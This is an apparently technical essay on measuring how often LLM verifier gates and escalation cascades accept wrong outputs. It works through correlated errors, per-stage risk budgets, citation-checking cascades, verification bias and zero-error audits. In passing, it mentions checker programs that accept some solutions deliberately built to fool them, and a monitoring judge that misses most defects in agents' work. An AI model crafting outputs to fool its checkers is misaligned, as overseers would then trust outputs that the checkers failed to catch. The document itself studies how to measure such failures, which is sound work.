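Published counts from a different experiment offer a partial test. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in answers to questions about company filings. Most dollar amounts, for instance, were off by 15–40%. Four language models from different developers then read the same answers, without the filings, and flagged figures that looked suspicious. Treating a missed figure as an acceptance, the paper's pairwise counts give these rates:

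| Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 2 accepts, of all 346 errors | Gate 2 accepts, of errors gate 1 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 43% (73 of 168) |
| Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 43% (72 of 168) |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen3.5-397B | 13% | 23% (38 of 168) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 47% (45 of 95) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-397B | 13% | 32% (30 of 95) |
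| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 13% | 30% (25 of 84) |

In every pair, the second model's miss rate on errors that the first model missed is 1.6 to 2.4 times its standalone rate. The correlations between the models' verdicts range from 0.28 to 0.42, so the value of 0.3 in Han's example is realistic for these models and errors. Repeated runs of a single model might well be more correlated than runs of models from different developers.

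Differences between types of figure explain only a small part of the overlap between the errors Gemini and DeepSeek missed. The models caught wrong percentages far more often than wrong dollar amounts, because a large shift in a percentage often looks absurd. But if Gemini and DeepSeek erred independently within each type of figure, both would miss about 26 errors, compared with the 23 predicted without separating the types. They both missed 45. Some errors must therefore be harder than others for both models, even among dollar amounts. For example, a modest change to a large company's costs can look plausible to any reader without the filing.

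These counts are for planted errors and say nothing about correct figures, so they can't give an accepted-error rate.

Singh and Pawar also tested an actual series of gates. In their pipeline, one model extracted figures, another computed ratios, a third wrote a report and a fourth edited it. After each of the first three steps, a program compared the numbers with reference values and attached corrections for the next model. These gates annotated errors instead of rejecting outputs, but the same question applies to their detection rates.

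Gate 1 flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, and the three gates together flagged 76.9%. Gate 1 missed about 85 errors, and the later gates caught only five of them, so they missed about 94% of the errors that reached them unflagged. This is partly because errors change form between gates. By the time gate 3 runs, a wrong figure may survive only as a sentence about rising costs, which a program that matches numbers can't check. The 94% therefore reflects both that the later gates receive harder errors and that some of the evidence needed to check them is gone.

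The paper multiplies the three gates' miss rates, 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, to predict that 10.6% of errors survive. Measured survival was 16.2%, and the paper attributes the gap to reformatted numbers. But the width of the confidence intervals suggests that each miss rate covers all 346 errors, not just those that earlier gates missed. If so, multiplying the rates assumes that the gates miss errors independently. In fact, 23.1% of the errors were not flagged by any gate, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Survival was lower than 23.1% because errors can also disappear when a later model leaves out the figure, as about 39% did with no gates.

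The gates' reported "false positive rate" of 0.4% also has an unusual denominator. One of the 266 interventions was a mistaken flag, so the rate is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of correct figures that the gates flagged.

### Correct outputs can be correlated too

Assuming that gates err independently can overestimate how many correct outputs they reject. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models check competition proofs several times, and rejected a proof if any check found an error. The gates in this cascade are repeated runs of one model.

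On 300 proofs, one pass by GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs. Its overall score, the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, was 0.78. Judging by that score, it accepted about a third of the incorrect proofs. If twelve passes were independent, all twelve would accept only 38% of the correct proofs, and the overall score would fall to about 0.55. The measured score with twelve passes instead rose to 0.87, which requires accepting at least three quarters of the correct proofs. A correct proof that passes once is evidently very likely to pass again.

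Correlation between gates lets more incorrect outputs through than independence predicts, but it also lets more correct outputs through. Whether another gate helps depends on which effect is stronger, so an estimate of ρ from incorrect outputs alone can't show when to stop adding gates.

Errors in the reference labels complicate the measurement of β here. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 rejected a proof labelled correct. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine and a minor one in another nine, and only two rejections were baseless. Of 20 such rejections by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were baseless. Some of a strict cascade's apparent false rejections can therefore be correct rejections of mislabelled proofs, but only when the verifier is strong.

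### Adding evidence instead of gates

Engineers learned from N-version programming to doubt that errors are independent. In this method for making software more reliable, separate teams write the same program and the system compares the results, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's 1986 finding that such programs don't fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee had already offered the explanation in 1985 that some inputs are hard for everyone. Han's varying α expresses the same idea for verifiers.

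*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton showing that using several versions can still improve reliability when their failures are correlated. But the gain has to be measured, because it can't be calculated by multiplying the individual failure rates.

The satellite case in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* is more extreme. Two supposedly separate checks on a satellite catalogue imported the same constants, so they could never disagree about what a status code meant. Their errors about the codes were perfectly correlated, and any further checks built on the same constants would have missed them too. Someone found the errors by going back to the catalogue's own definitions of the codes.

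*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as Han about blind spots. If a group of critics all miss a certain share of false claims, adding critics of the same kind can't push the remaining error below that share. The paper recommends new sources of evidence, such as tools, human expertise or formal checks.

Han recommends a different model family, a different medium or an outside source of evidence. This goes beyond the basic theory, which assumes the gates are interchangeable. Gates from different families would each need their own α for every output, a case Han leaves to future work. The overlap between Singh and Pawar's four models suggests that changing the developer is not enough when every model judges the same text without the source document.

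Changing what each gate examines can also help. Huang and colleagues tested having the model check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. This scored 0.85 with GPT-5-mini, close to the 0.87 from twelve passes over the whole proof, at a fifth of the cost. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite each proof as short modules with explicit premises and conclusions, then check each module separately. They repeated both steps up to eight times and accepted a proof only if every run did. At the same precision, this found more of the known errors in research papers than repeated checks of the original text did. Precision here is the share of flags that are right, so the result doesn't give the share of accepted proofs that are wrong.

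## Escalation cascades: later stages see only the cases that earlier ones declined

In an escalation cascade, a query goes first to a cheap model. If a verifier accepts the answer, the user gets it. Otherwise, the query moves to another stage, usually with a stronger and more expensive model. Developers build these cascades to save money, since the expensive model runs only on queries where the cheap model's answer was rejected. An answer needs only one verifier's approval, unlike in a series of gates, where every verifier must approve it.

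Each stage has its own generator and verifier, and the verifier is often a cutoff on the model's confidence score. Resampling is the special case in which all the stages are identical.

### Three probabilities for each stage

Three probabilities describe what a stage does. Write *r* for the probability that a query reaches the stage, *a* for the probability that the stage accepts its answer once a query has reached it, and *q* for the stage's accepted-error rate. The product *raq* is the share of all queries that end with a wrong answer from that stage. Each query ends with at most one accepted answer, so no error counts twice and the products add up:

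accepted-error share = *r*₁*a*₁*q*₁ + *r*₂*a*₂*q*₂ + *r*₃*a*₃*q*₃ + …

The sum is exact even if the stages tend to make the same mistakes, because each stage's *a* and *q* describe only the queries that reach it.

Take 1,000 queries and three stages:

| Stage | Queries that reach it | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accepted-error rate | Contribution to the accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
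| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 14 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 300 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 2.0% |
| Whole cascade | 1,000 | 950 | 74 | 7.8% | 7.4% |

For stage 2, the product is 0.3 × 0.667 × 0.2, or 4%. Across the whole cascade, 74 of 1,000 queries end with an accepted wrong answer, so the accepted-error share is 7.4%. The cascade accepts no answer for 50 of the queries, so its accepted-error rate is 74 out of 950 accepted answers, or 7.8%.

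The overall rate is the average of the three stage rates, weighted by each stage's share of the accepted answers. The plain average, 20.7%, is misleading because it gives the 50 answers from stage 3 as much weight as the 700 from stage 1.

Stage 3 has the highest accepted-error rate, but stage 2 releases twice as many errors, so halving the rate would remove 20 errors at stage 2 and 10 at stage 3. A user who knows an answer came from stage 3 still has reason to distrust it, since two in five such answers are wrong.

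### The same stage on harder queries

A developer might test stage 2 on all 1,000 queries before putting it in the cascade. Stage 1 will later take away the queries it finds easy, and most of those are easy for stage 2 as well. Suppose the test gives the results in the first column below:

| Stage 2 | On all 1,000 queries | On the 300 that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers before the check | 130 (13%) | 110 (37%) |
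| Answers accepted | 880 | 200 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 50 | 40 |
| False-accept rate | 38% | 36% |
| Accepted-error rate | 5.7% | 20% |

Based on the test, the developer would expect about 11 errors among the 200 answers that stage 2 contributes, but there are 40. The false-accept rate is nearly the same in both columns. Most of the extra errors come from the base error rate, which nearly triples, and the rest from the true-accept rate, which falls from 95% to 84%.

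Changing one stage's cutoff also changes the error rates of later stages. Suppose the operator makes stage 1 stricter, so that it declines 100 of the 700 queries it used to accept, including 8 that it got wrong. Stage 2 accepts its own answers to all 100 and also gets 8 wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 2% to 1% (6 of 600) at stage 1 and from 20% to 16% (48 of 300) at stage 2. An operator who watches only these rates would see an improvement, but the cascade still releases 74 errors in 950 answers, and it costs more to run.

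Stage 2 is useful only if it can answer the queries that stage 1 declines. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested how often this holds, using eight language models, five benchmarks and nine confidence scores. The last model in these cascades always answers, so the accepted-error share and the accepted-error rate both equal the share of wrong answers. For each budget, Bouchard chose the best models and cutoffs on half of the queries and measured accuracy on the other half.

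Cascades of two models beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. Overfitting explains part of this, since longer cascades have more cutoffs to tune. But a third model added little even when Bouchard chose and evaluated the cascades on the same queries, where overfitting could not lower their measured accuracy.

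Bouchard traces the rest to what the confidence scores measure. A low score can mean that this particular model is wrong, or that the query is hard for every model. In the second case, escalation sends the query to a model that will probably fail too. Bouchard expresses this as an identity for the accuracy gained by escalating low-scoring queries instead of the same number chosen at random, averaged over all escalation rates:

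average gain = *r* × (*G* for this stage's answer − *G* for the later answer)

*G* = π(1 − π)(AUROC − ½)

Here π is the share of correct answers among the queries that reach the stage. AUROC is the probability that the score is higher for a randomly chosen query with a correct answer than for one with an incorrect answer. Both *G* terms use the same score, the first to predict whether the current model is right and the second to predict whether later stages would be right. A score that reflects shared difficulty raises both terms, and they partly cancel.

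To test this, Bouchard simulated scores that all predicted their own model's correctness equally well, with an AUROC of 0.9. When the scores reflected only that model's correctness, adding a third model gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. When the scores reflected shared difficulty as much as possible, the gain disappeared on all four. In that condition on MATH, the first-stage score predicted the later answer's correctness (AUROC 0.93) better than its own model's, and escalating queries at random would have been 1.1 points more accurate. The real scores in the selected two-model cascades had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80. All the results come from one pool of models, and the simulations are better evidence that shared difficulty could cause the pattern than of how much of the pattern it explains.

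### A risk budget for each stage

Because the stages' contributions can be added together, an operator can set a limit for the whole cascade and divide it among the stages. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical guarantee, CompCRC, based on this idea. It calls the accepted-error share "accepted-error risk" and illustrates the choice of denominator with a stage that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong. The stage's error rate among accepted answers is 20%, but it contributes only 2% to the risk, and only the 2% can be added to the figures for other stages.

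The method uses separate data for each of three steps. In the experiments, Sun and colleagues first used 255 queries to build candidate cascades, each with a cutoff for every stage and a way of dividing the budget. They then chose the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy on another 1,000 queries. In the last step, certification, they froze that cascade and gave each stage its own fresh set of 318 or 384 queries. They ran the whole cascade on every query in the set and counted the wrong answers that this stage accepted. With *m* such answers among *n* queries, the stage passes if:

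(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the stage's budget

The denominator includes queries that never reach the stage. The operator deploys the cascade if every stage passes, and otherwise uses a fallback policy chosen in advance.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next query as an error. The proof assumes that future queries are exchangeable with the certification queries, meaning that any of the *n* + 1 was equally likely to be the future one. If the stage passes, wrong answers make up at most the budgeted share of all *n* + 1 queries, even if the next answer is wrong. So the probability that the stage passes and then accepts a wrong answer to the next query is no higher than its budget. Adding these bounds across stages gives the guarantee for the whole cascade, even if the stages' errors are correlated.

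This probability is an average over the certification samples the operator might have drawn. A failed certification counts as zero risk, because answers from the fallback policy are never "accepted". The guarantee therefore covers the whole procedure, including failed certifications, and a cascade that has passed could still exceed the budget. For example, a cascade with a true accepted-error share of 60% might pass a 45% budget once in 1,000 certifications. The procedure as a whole would easily comply, but people using the cascade that one time would not be protected.

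Certifying stages separately shows where a cascade fails, but it can also reject a cascade whose total is within budget. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues tried a total budget of 25%. The three certification figures added up to 18.2%, but stage 3's figure was 3.12%, above its own budget of 3.07%. That figure came from 11 wrong answers among 384 queries, and stage 3 would have passed with 10.

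A stage budget also doesn't limit the share of a stage's accepted answers that are wrong. Stage 3 could be wrong every time and stay within a budget of 3.07% if it accepted few enough queries. An operator who wants to limit the accepted-error rate could set the same ceiling on that rate at every stage. The overall rate is a weighted average of the stage rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also provides separate guarantees for each tier in a cascade of language-model judges.

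### How much a budget of 45% promises

Sun and colleagues compare methods at a total budget of 45%, where their cascade passed certification on all three benchmarks. MMLU covers general knowledge, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The cascade ran Llama-3.2-3B, then GLM-4-9B, then Qwen3-14B. Global-CRC, the main rival, certifies only the total. The table gives the accepted-error share on 300 test queries per benchmark, with cost in brackets relative to a simple routing method:

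| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCRC | 16.7% (1.29) | 23.7% (1.11) | 35.0% (1.11) |
| Global-CRC | 18.0% (1.20) | 25.3% (1.12) | 37.0% (1.59) |
| GLM-4-9B alone, every answer accepted | 15.0% (1.10) | 13.3% (1.05) | 30.7% (1.07) |

CompCRC released fewer errors than Global-CRC on every benchmark, but only by four, five and six queries out of 300. It was 30% cheaper on HellaSwag and 7% more expensive on MMLU.

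The last row suggests that the guarantee has little value at this level. GLM-4-9B, the middle model, made fewer errors at lower cost on all three benchmarks when it answered everything unchecked, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Meeting a budget that an unchecked model meets so easily is weak evidence that a cascade is safe to use. Even the smallest budgets at which CompCRC passed (35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag) were above GLM-4-9B's observed error rates. The guarantee also doesn't apply if an operator tries several budgets and then picks the smallest one that passes.

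These cascades needed large budgets because they accepted many wrong answers, not because of a mathematical limit. With 384 certification queries, a stage that made no errors could pass with a budget as low as 0.26%.

A cascade can also lower its accepted-error share by accepting fewer answers. One that accepted 450 of 1,000 queries would meet a 45% budget even if all 450 answers were wrong. Dividing the budget by the share of queries accepted gives the corresponding limit on the accepted-error rate, which is 100% in this example. This had little effect in the experiments, because the cascade accepted an answer to every test query on MMLU and HellaSwag and to 297 of 300 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the accepted-error share was therefore 23.7% and the accepted-error rate 23.9%.

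The cascade accepted no answer to the other three GSM8K queries. In the standard cascade that *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes, a query that the last model declines is discarded. CompCRC instead returns the most confident of the answers already generated, but doesn't count it as accepted. The published accuracy implies 74 wrong answers on GSM8K, of which 71 were accepted, so all three fallback answers were wrong and none counted towards the budget. Three errors hardly matter, but a cascade that declined more often could give users many wrong answers without affecting its certified risk. Sun and colleagues list joint control of accepted and fallback errors as future work.

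On MMLU, the three stages' wrong accepted answers added up to about 40% of queries in certification, compared with 16.7% in the test. On GSM8K and HellaSwag, the corresponding totals were within 3 points of each other. With samples of this size, chance can't plausibly account for the MMLU gap, and Sun and colleagues don't explain it. The certification questions may have been harder. Llama-3.2-3B got 25.3% of the test questions wrong when it answered all of them, but in certification its accepted wrong answers alone made up 25.5% of queries. If so, the error was on the safe side this time, but the guarantee would break if future queries were that much harder than those used to certify the cascade.

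### A cascade that checks citations

Escalation can also send the same output to another verifier instead of producing a new answer. Kim and colleagues built such a cascade to find faulty references in scientific papers. Stage 1 is bibtex-updater, a rule-based program that looks up each reference in bibliographic databases and marks it valid, hallucinated or uncertain. Only the uncertain references go to stage 2, a language model that can run up to five searches. The main comparison used 1,119 references, of which 606 were faulty. Stage 1 accepted 498, flagged 384 and forwarded 237.

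The published catch rates and false-flag rates apply to the whole set. With GPT-5.1 at stage 2, the cascade caught 97.4% of the 606 faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the 513 valid ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. For the forwarded references, Kim and colleagues report how many verdicts of each kind the models gave, but not how many were right. GPT-5.1 accepted 11 of the 237 and flagged the other 226.

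The other counts determine the missing error rates almost exactly. The GPT-5.1 cascade accepted 16 faulty references. The Sonnet cascade, which has the same stage 1, accepted only six, so stage 1 accepted at most six. It accepted at least five, because GPT-5.1 itself accepted only 11 references in total.

| | References that reach it | Accepted | Faulty among accepted | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
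| Stage 1: bibtex-updater | 1,119 | 498 | 5 or 6 | 1.0–1.2% |
| Stage 2: GPT-5.1 | 237 | 11 | 10 or 11 | 91–100% |
| Whole cascade | 1,119 | 509 | 16 | 3.1% |

At least ten of the 11 references that GPT-5.1 cleared were faulty, although the cascade's overall accepted-error rate was only 3.1%. GPT-5.1 accepted only about 5% of the faulty references it received. Most of the references it cleared were still faulty because at least 216 of the 237 forwarded to it (91%) were faulty, and it accepted at most one valid reference.

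The language model contributed little to the cascade's good results on this set. Sonnet accepted two of the forwarded references, flagged 151 and left 84 undecided, which the figures above count as flags. Flagging all 237 without using a model would have missed five or six faulty references and wrongly flagged 20 or 21 valid ones. The cascade with Sonnet missed six and wrongly flagged 19. With GPT-5.1, the cascade did worse than it would have with no second stage.

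When Kim and colleagues tested bibtex-updater on its own, it missed 18% of all faulty references if they counted its undecided cases as accepted, and 0.8% if they left those cases out. Neither figure can be used for stage 1 of the cascade, because the tool was undecided on 154 references in that test, not 237. They also developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's categories of error, and they treat its results and the cascade's as an upper bound.

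At the 2% base error rate from the earlier conference example, Kim and colleagues calculate that 25% of flags would be correct for bibtex-updater alone, 10% for Sonnet alone and under 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They conclude that the base rate hardly affects the ranking of the tools but greatly affects how useful they are in practice. They don't calculate this for the cascades, but the same formula gives 35% for the cascade with Sonnet. On a second set of references, that cascade wrongly flagged 5.8% of valid entries, which would lower the 35% figure to 26%.

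Those forecasts assume that the cascade's overall rates stay fixed, which is doubtful because the mix of cases reaching stage 2 could change. In the benchmark, stage 1 forwarded at least 216 faulty references and at most 21 valid ones. If it forwarded the same share of each type from 10,000 references with 200 faulty, stage 2 would receive about 71 faulty and up to 400 valid references. As few as 15% of the forwarded cases would then be faulty, compared with at least 91% in the benchmark. A second stage that flags almost everything looks accurate in the benchmark, but most of its flags could be wrong at a conference.

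Kim and colleagues recommend that a conference with limited time to review flags use a tool that rarely flags valid references, and add the cascade if it needs to catch more faulty ones. Where faulty references are common, or missing one has serious consequences, they prefer a tool that catches more of them, even though it raises more false alarms.

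## Measuring the rates and knowing which one a guarantee bounds

The error rates for the citation cascade had to be inferred from published totals. An operator who can choose which outputs to label doesn't have to do this, but the choice of outputs determines which rates the operator can estimate.

### What each set of labels can reveal

| Outputs labelled | Accepted-error rate | α and β | Base error rate |
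|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs only | Yes | No | No |
| A constructed test set | No | Yes, for the errors in the set | No |
| Random samples of accepted and of rejected outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row also requires the acceptance rate, which the system's logs provide.

A study by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, is close to the first row. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that uses unit tests as the verifier. The tests had accepted 265 of the patches and rejected only 31. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the accepted patches, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Some rejections by maintainers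 were about code quality, so "incorrect" here means "not fit to merge" and can include patches that fix the issue.

The "roughly half" figure is an accepted-error rate. An appendix to the study uses "false positive rate" for the share of passing patches that maintainers merge, which is precision.

Reviews of passing patches can't show how many bad patches the tests stopped, but METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which lets us estimate α. Five models each attempted 95 issues, and about 210 of the 475 patches failed. The pass rate exceeded the merge rate by an average of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, so about 166 or 115 unacceptable patches passed. That puts α at roughly 44% before the adjustment or 35% after it. The evidence for the assumption is thin because it comes from only 31 failing patches,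 covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on one of those issues, but with a sample this small, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%.

*VerifierBench* is an example of the second row. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs that check solutions to a task, then ran each program on hidden solutions whose correctness was known. The benchmark has 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions to 222 tasks. The programs written by GPT-6-astra, the best model in the main comparison, accepted 1,012 of the valid solutions and 228 of the invalid ones, which gives a β of 65% and an α of 6.7%.

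Of the solutions these programs accepted, 18% were invalid. That figure depends on the share of all solutions that were invalid, which the designers set at 69%. If the share were 20%, the same α and β would give an accepted-error rate of 2.5%. α also depends on the mix of invalid solutions the designers chose, because the programs accepted 5.5% of ordinary errors and 10.5% of deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

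### Auditing both sides

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 outputs and accepts 7,400. Reviewers label 300 random accepted outputs and find 8 wrong, then label 300 random rejected outputs and find 208 wrong. Each label from the accepted side stands for about 24.7 outputs (7,400 / 300), and each label from the rejected side stands for about 8.7 (2,600 / 300). Scaling up the counts gives every rate:

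| | Among the 600 labelled | Scaled to all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect and accepted | 8 | 197 |
| Incorrect and rejected | 208 | 1,803 |
| Correct and accepted | 292 | 7,203 |
| Correct and rejected | 92 | 797 |
| Base error rate | 36% | 20% |
| False-accept rate (α) | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| True-accept rate (β) | 76% | 90% |

The accepted-error rate is 8 in 300, or 2.7%, and needs no scaling because it involves only one side.

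The middle column shows the rates without the scaling. The reviewers labelled a larger fraction of the rejected outputs, so caught errors are overrepresented and the estimate of α is less than half its true value. Statisticians call this verification bias. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983 for medical tests, where patients with a positive result are more likely to have the follow-up examination that settles the diagnosis. Their correction is the scaling used above. It works if, among outputs with the same verdict, the chance of being labelled doesn't depend on whether the output is wrong. Random sampling guarantees this, but selecting outputs by user complaints doesn't, because people are more likely to complain about wrong outputs.

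Labelling only accepted outputs is the extreme case. Every error the reviewers find has been accepted, so an unscaled α would be 100%.

The estimate of α is uncertain even with 600 labels, because it depends heavily on the 8 accepted errors. Its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 18%. Moving 200 of the labels from the rejected side to the accepted side would narrow it to about 6–16%. A plain random sample of 600 outputs would contain about 444 accepted ones, so it would do almost as well, and it wouldn't need scaling. Sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately is more useful when one verdict is rare. One verdict per output is enough to measure all these rates, but measuring the correlation between gates requires repeated verdicts.

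### Estimating the base error rate from the acceptance rate

An operator who already knows α and β can estimate the base error rate without labelling any new outputs. The acceptance rate is *a* = *e*α + (1 − *e*)β, and solving for *e* gives:

*e* = (β − *a*) / (β − α)

With β at 90%, α at 10% and an acceptance rate of 74%, *e* is 0.16 / 0.8, or 20%. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

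*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to benchmarks that language models grade. Researchers often report the share of answers the judge accepts as if it were the share that are correct. For a judge with an α of 30% and a β of 90%, the reported score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. The correction removes this bias if α and β are known.

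In practice, researchers estimate α and β from labelled examples, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If each rate in the example above came from 100 labelled outputs, the estimate of *e* would be 20%, give or take 6 percentage points, even with unlimited unlabelled outputs. Most of that uncertainty comes from β, because most of the outputs are correct. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using a small pilot to decide how many correct and incorrect outputs to label. In this example, the best split of 200 labels is about 160 correct outputs and 40 incorrect ones, which reduces the margin to about 5 points.

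*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when β and α are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. If β is 90% and α is 83%, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate moves the estimate of *e* by about 14 points.

Too few labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests a judge that decides whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, only three labelled titles were from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The overall rate can also be close to correct even when individual verdicts are wrong. In the same paper, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points.

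When a verifier flags nothing, its output alone can't show whether defects are rare or the verifier is missing them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitors customer-transaction agents and catches about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one data set the judge flagged nothing, and the paper argues that no correction can recover the true defect rate from a signal that is always zero. If the judge caught a fifth of the defects in that data, a long run without flags would be good evidence that defects were rare. But its catch rate there may have been much lower than a fifth.

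The most serious risk is using an old α for new outputs. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased when the calibration data and the new data differ, but this requires α and β to be the same in both. It therefore covers a change in how many answers are wrong but not a change in how hard the errors are to catch. Suppose an operator calibrated the verifier Qwen2.5-72B on answers from Llama-3.1-8B (an α of 32%) and then used it on answers from Qwen3-32B (an α of 83%). In the earlier illustration, the verifier accepted 88.6% of the Qwen3-32B answers, and from that figure the operator would calculate:

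| | Estimated with the old α | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | 2.4% | 20% |
| Accepted-error rate | 0.9% | 18.7% |

Labeling a random sample of the new outputs avoids this mistake. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers prediction-powered inference, which starts from the error rate in such a sample and uses the verifier's verdicts on the remaining outputs only to make the estimate more precise. This method needs new labels for each generator, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate can reuse old ones if α and β haven't changed.

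### When the reference labels are wrong

Even a small share of mistaken labels can distort the audit. Suppose reviewers recognize every error but mark 2% of correct outputs as wrong. Of the 10,000 outputs in the example, about 7,200 are correct and accepted, so the mistaken labels add 144 apparent errors to the 200 real ones. The measured accepted-error rate rises from 2.7% to 4.6%, and the measured α rises from 10% to 16%. The effect is much smaller among rejected outputs, because only about 800 of them are correct.

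METR faced this problem with its maintainers, who approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate for reviewers who approve 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If the reviewers also approved 10% of bad patches, the corrected figure would be 41%.

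Reference labels from a program can be wrong too. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) grade mathematical answers with a program that compares each final answer with a reference answer. They checked the program against GPT-5.5 on 997 responses. The program rejected 829, and GPT-5.5 accepted 127 of those. If we took the program's verdicts as reference labels, GPT-5.5 would have an α of about 15%.

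One of the researchers then examined 40 of the 127 disputed responses without seeing either verdict, and could determine whether 34 of them were correct. Extrapolating from those 34 suggests that the program had failed to recognize a correct answer or had used a defective reference answer in about 87 of the 127 cases, and that GPT-5.5 was wrong in the other 40 or so. If the responses that both rejected were all incorrect, GPT-5.5's α was about 40 in 742, or 5%. Treating the program's verdicts as correct would have given an α almost three times as high.

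Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original benchmarks' verifiers were faulty. For 35 of the 45, the program that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

### When the audit finds no errors

A verifier that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a substantial error rate. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* independent cases is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

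The count *n* must match the rate. It is the number of incorrect outputs for α and the number of accepted outputs for the accepted-error rate. If a verifier with a β of 90% accepts none of the incorrect outputs in a random sample of 1,000, the limits are:

| Base error rate | Incorrect outputs | Upper limit on α | Accepted outputs | Upper limit on the accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% | 450 | 0.7% |
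| 20% | 200 | 1.5% | 720 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 20 | 14% | 882 | 0.3% |

In the last row, the sample is enough to show that accepted outputs are rarely wrong, but it provides little evidence of how well the verifier stops errors. Showing that α is below 1% takes about 300 incorrect outputs, none of them accepted. If 2% of outputs are wrong, finding that many means labelling about 15,000. Avoiding that much labelling is a good reason to build a test set of constructed errors, even though they may be easier to catch than real ones.

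Wang and colleagues gave 400 responses to both their grading program and a small language-model judge. Both accepted 217 and both rejected 124. The judge accepted the other 59, which the program had rejected, and never rejected a response that the program had accepted. Wang and colleagues therefore report zero false positives and use the rule of three to set an upper limit of 3/400, or 0.75%, on the program's "false-positive rate".

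The 400 includes correct responses, which can't be false positives. The paper doesn't say how many responses were incorrect, but its counts narrow this down. If the program accepted no incorrect responses, all of them are among the 183 it rejected. If the 59 disputed responses were correct and the 124 that both graders rejected were incorrect, the number is 124. The same zero therefore supports three different limits:

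| Rate | Denominator | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted-error share | 400 responses | 0.75% |
| Accepted-error rate | 217 accepted responses | 1.4% |
| False-accept rate (α) | 124 to 183 incorrect responses | 1.6–2.4% |

The correct limit on α is two to three times the published one. That is still low, but all three limits assume that the judge would have detected a false acceptance. This judge accepted almost a third of the responses that the program rejected, and it used the same reference answers as the program, so a response that matched a defective reference would probably have passed both graders. The zero is mainly evidence that the program is stricter than a lenient judge.

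### Outputs from one task are not independent evidence

The rule of three also assumes independent cases. Outputs for the same task often pass or fail together, because the verifier makes the same mistake on all of them.

Yin and colleagues found this pattern in an extreme form. In the records they analyzed for nine models, 88–96% of all wrongly rejected solutions came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. For example, one agent wrote a verifier for a banking task but left a harmless lookup tool off its list of permitted tools, so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions.

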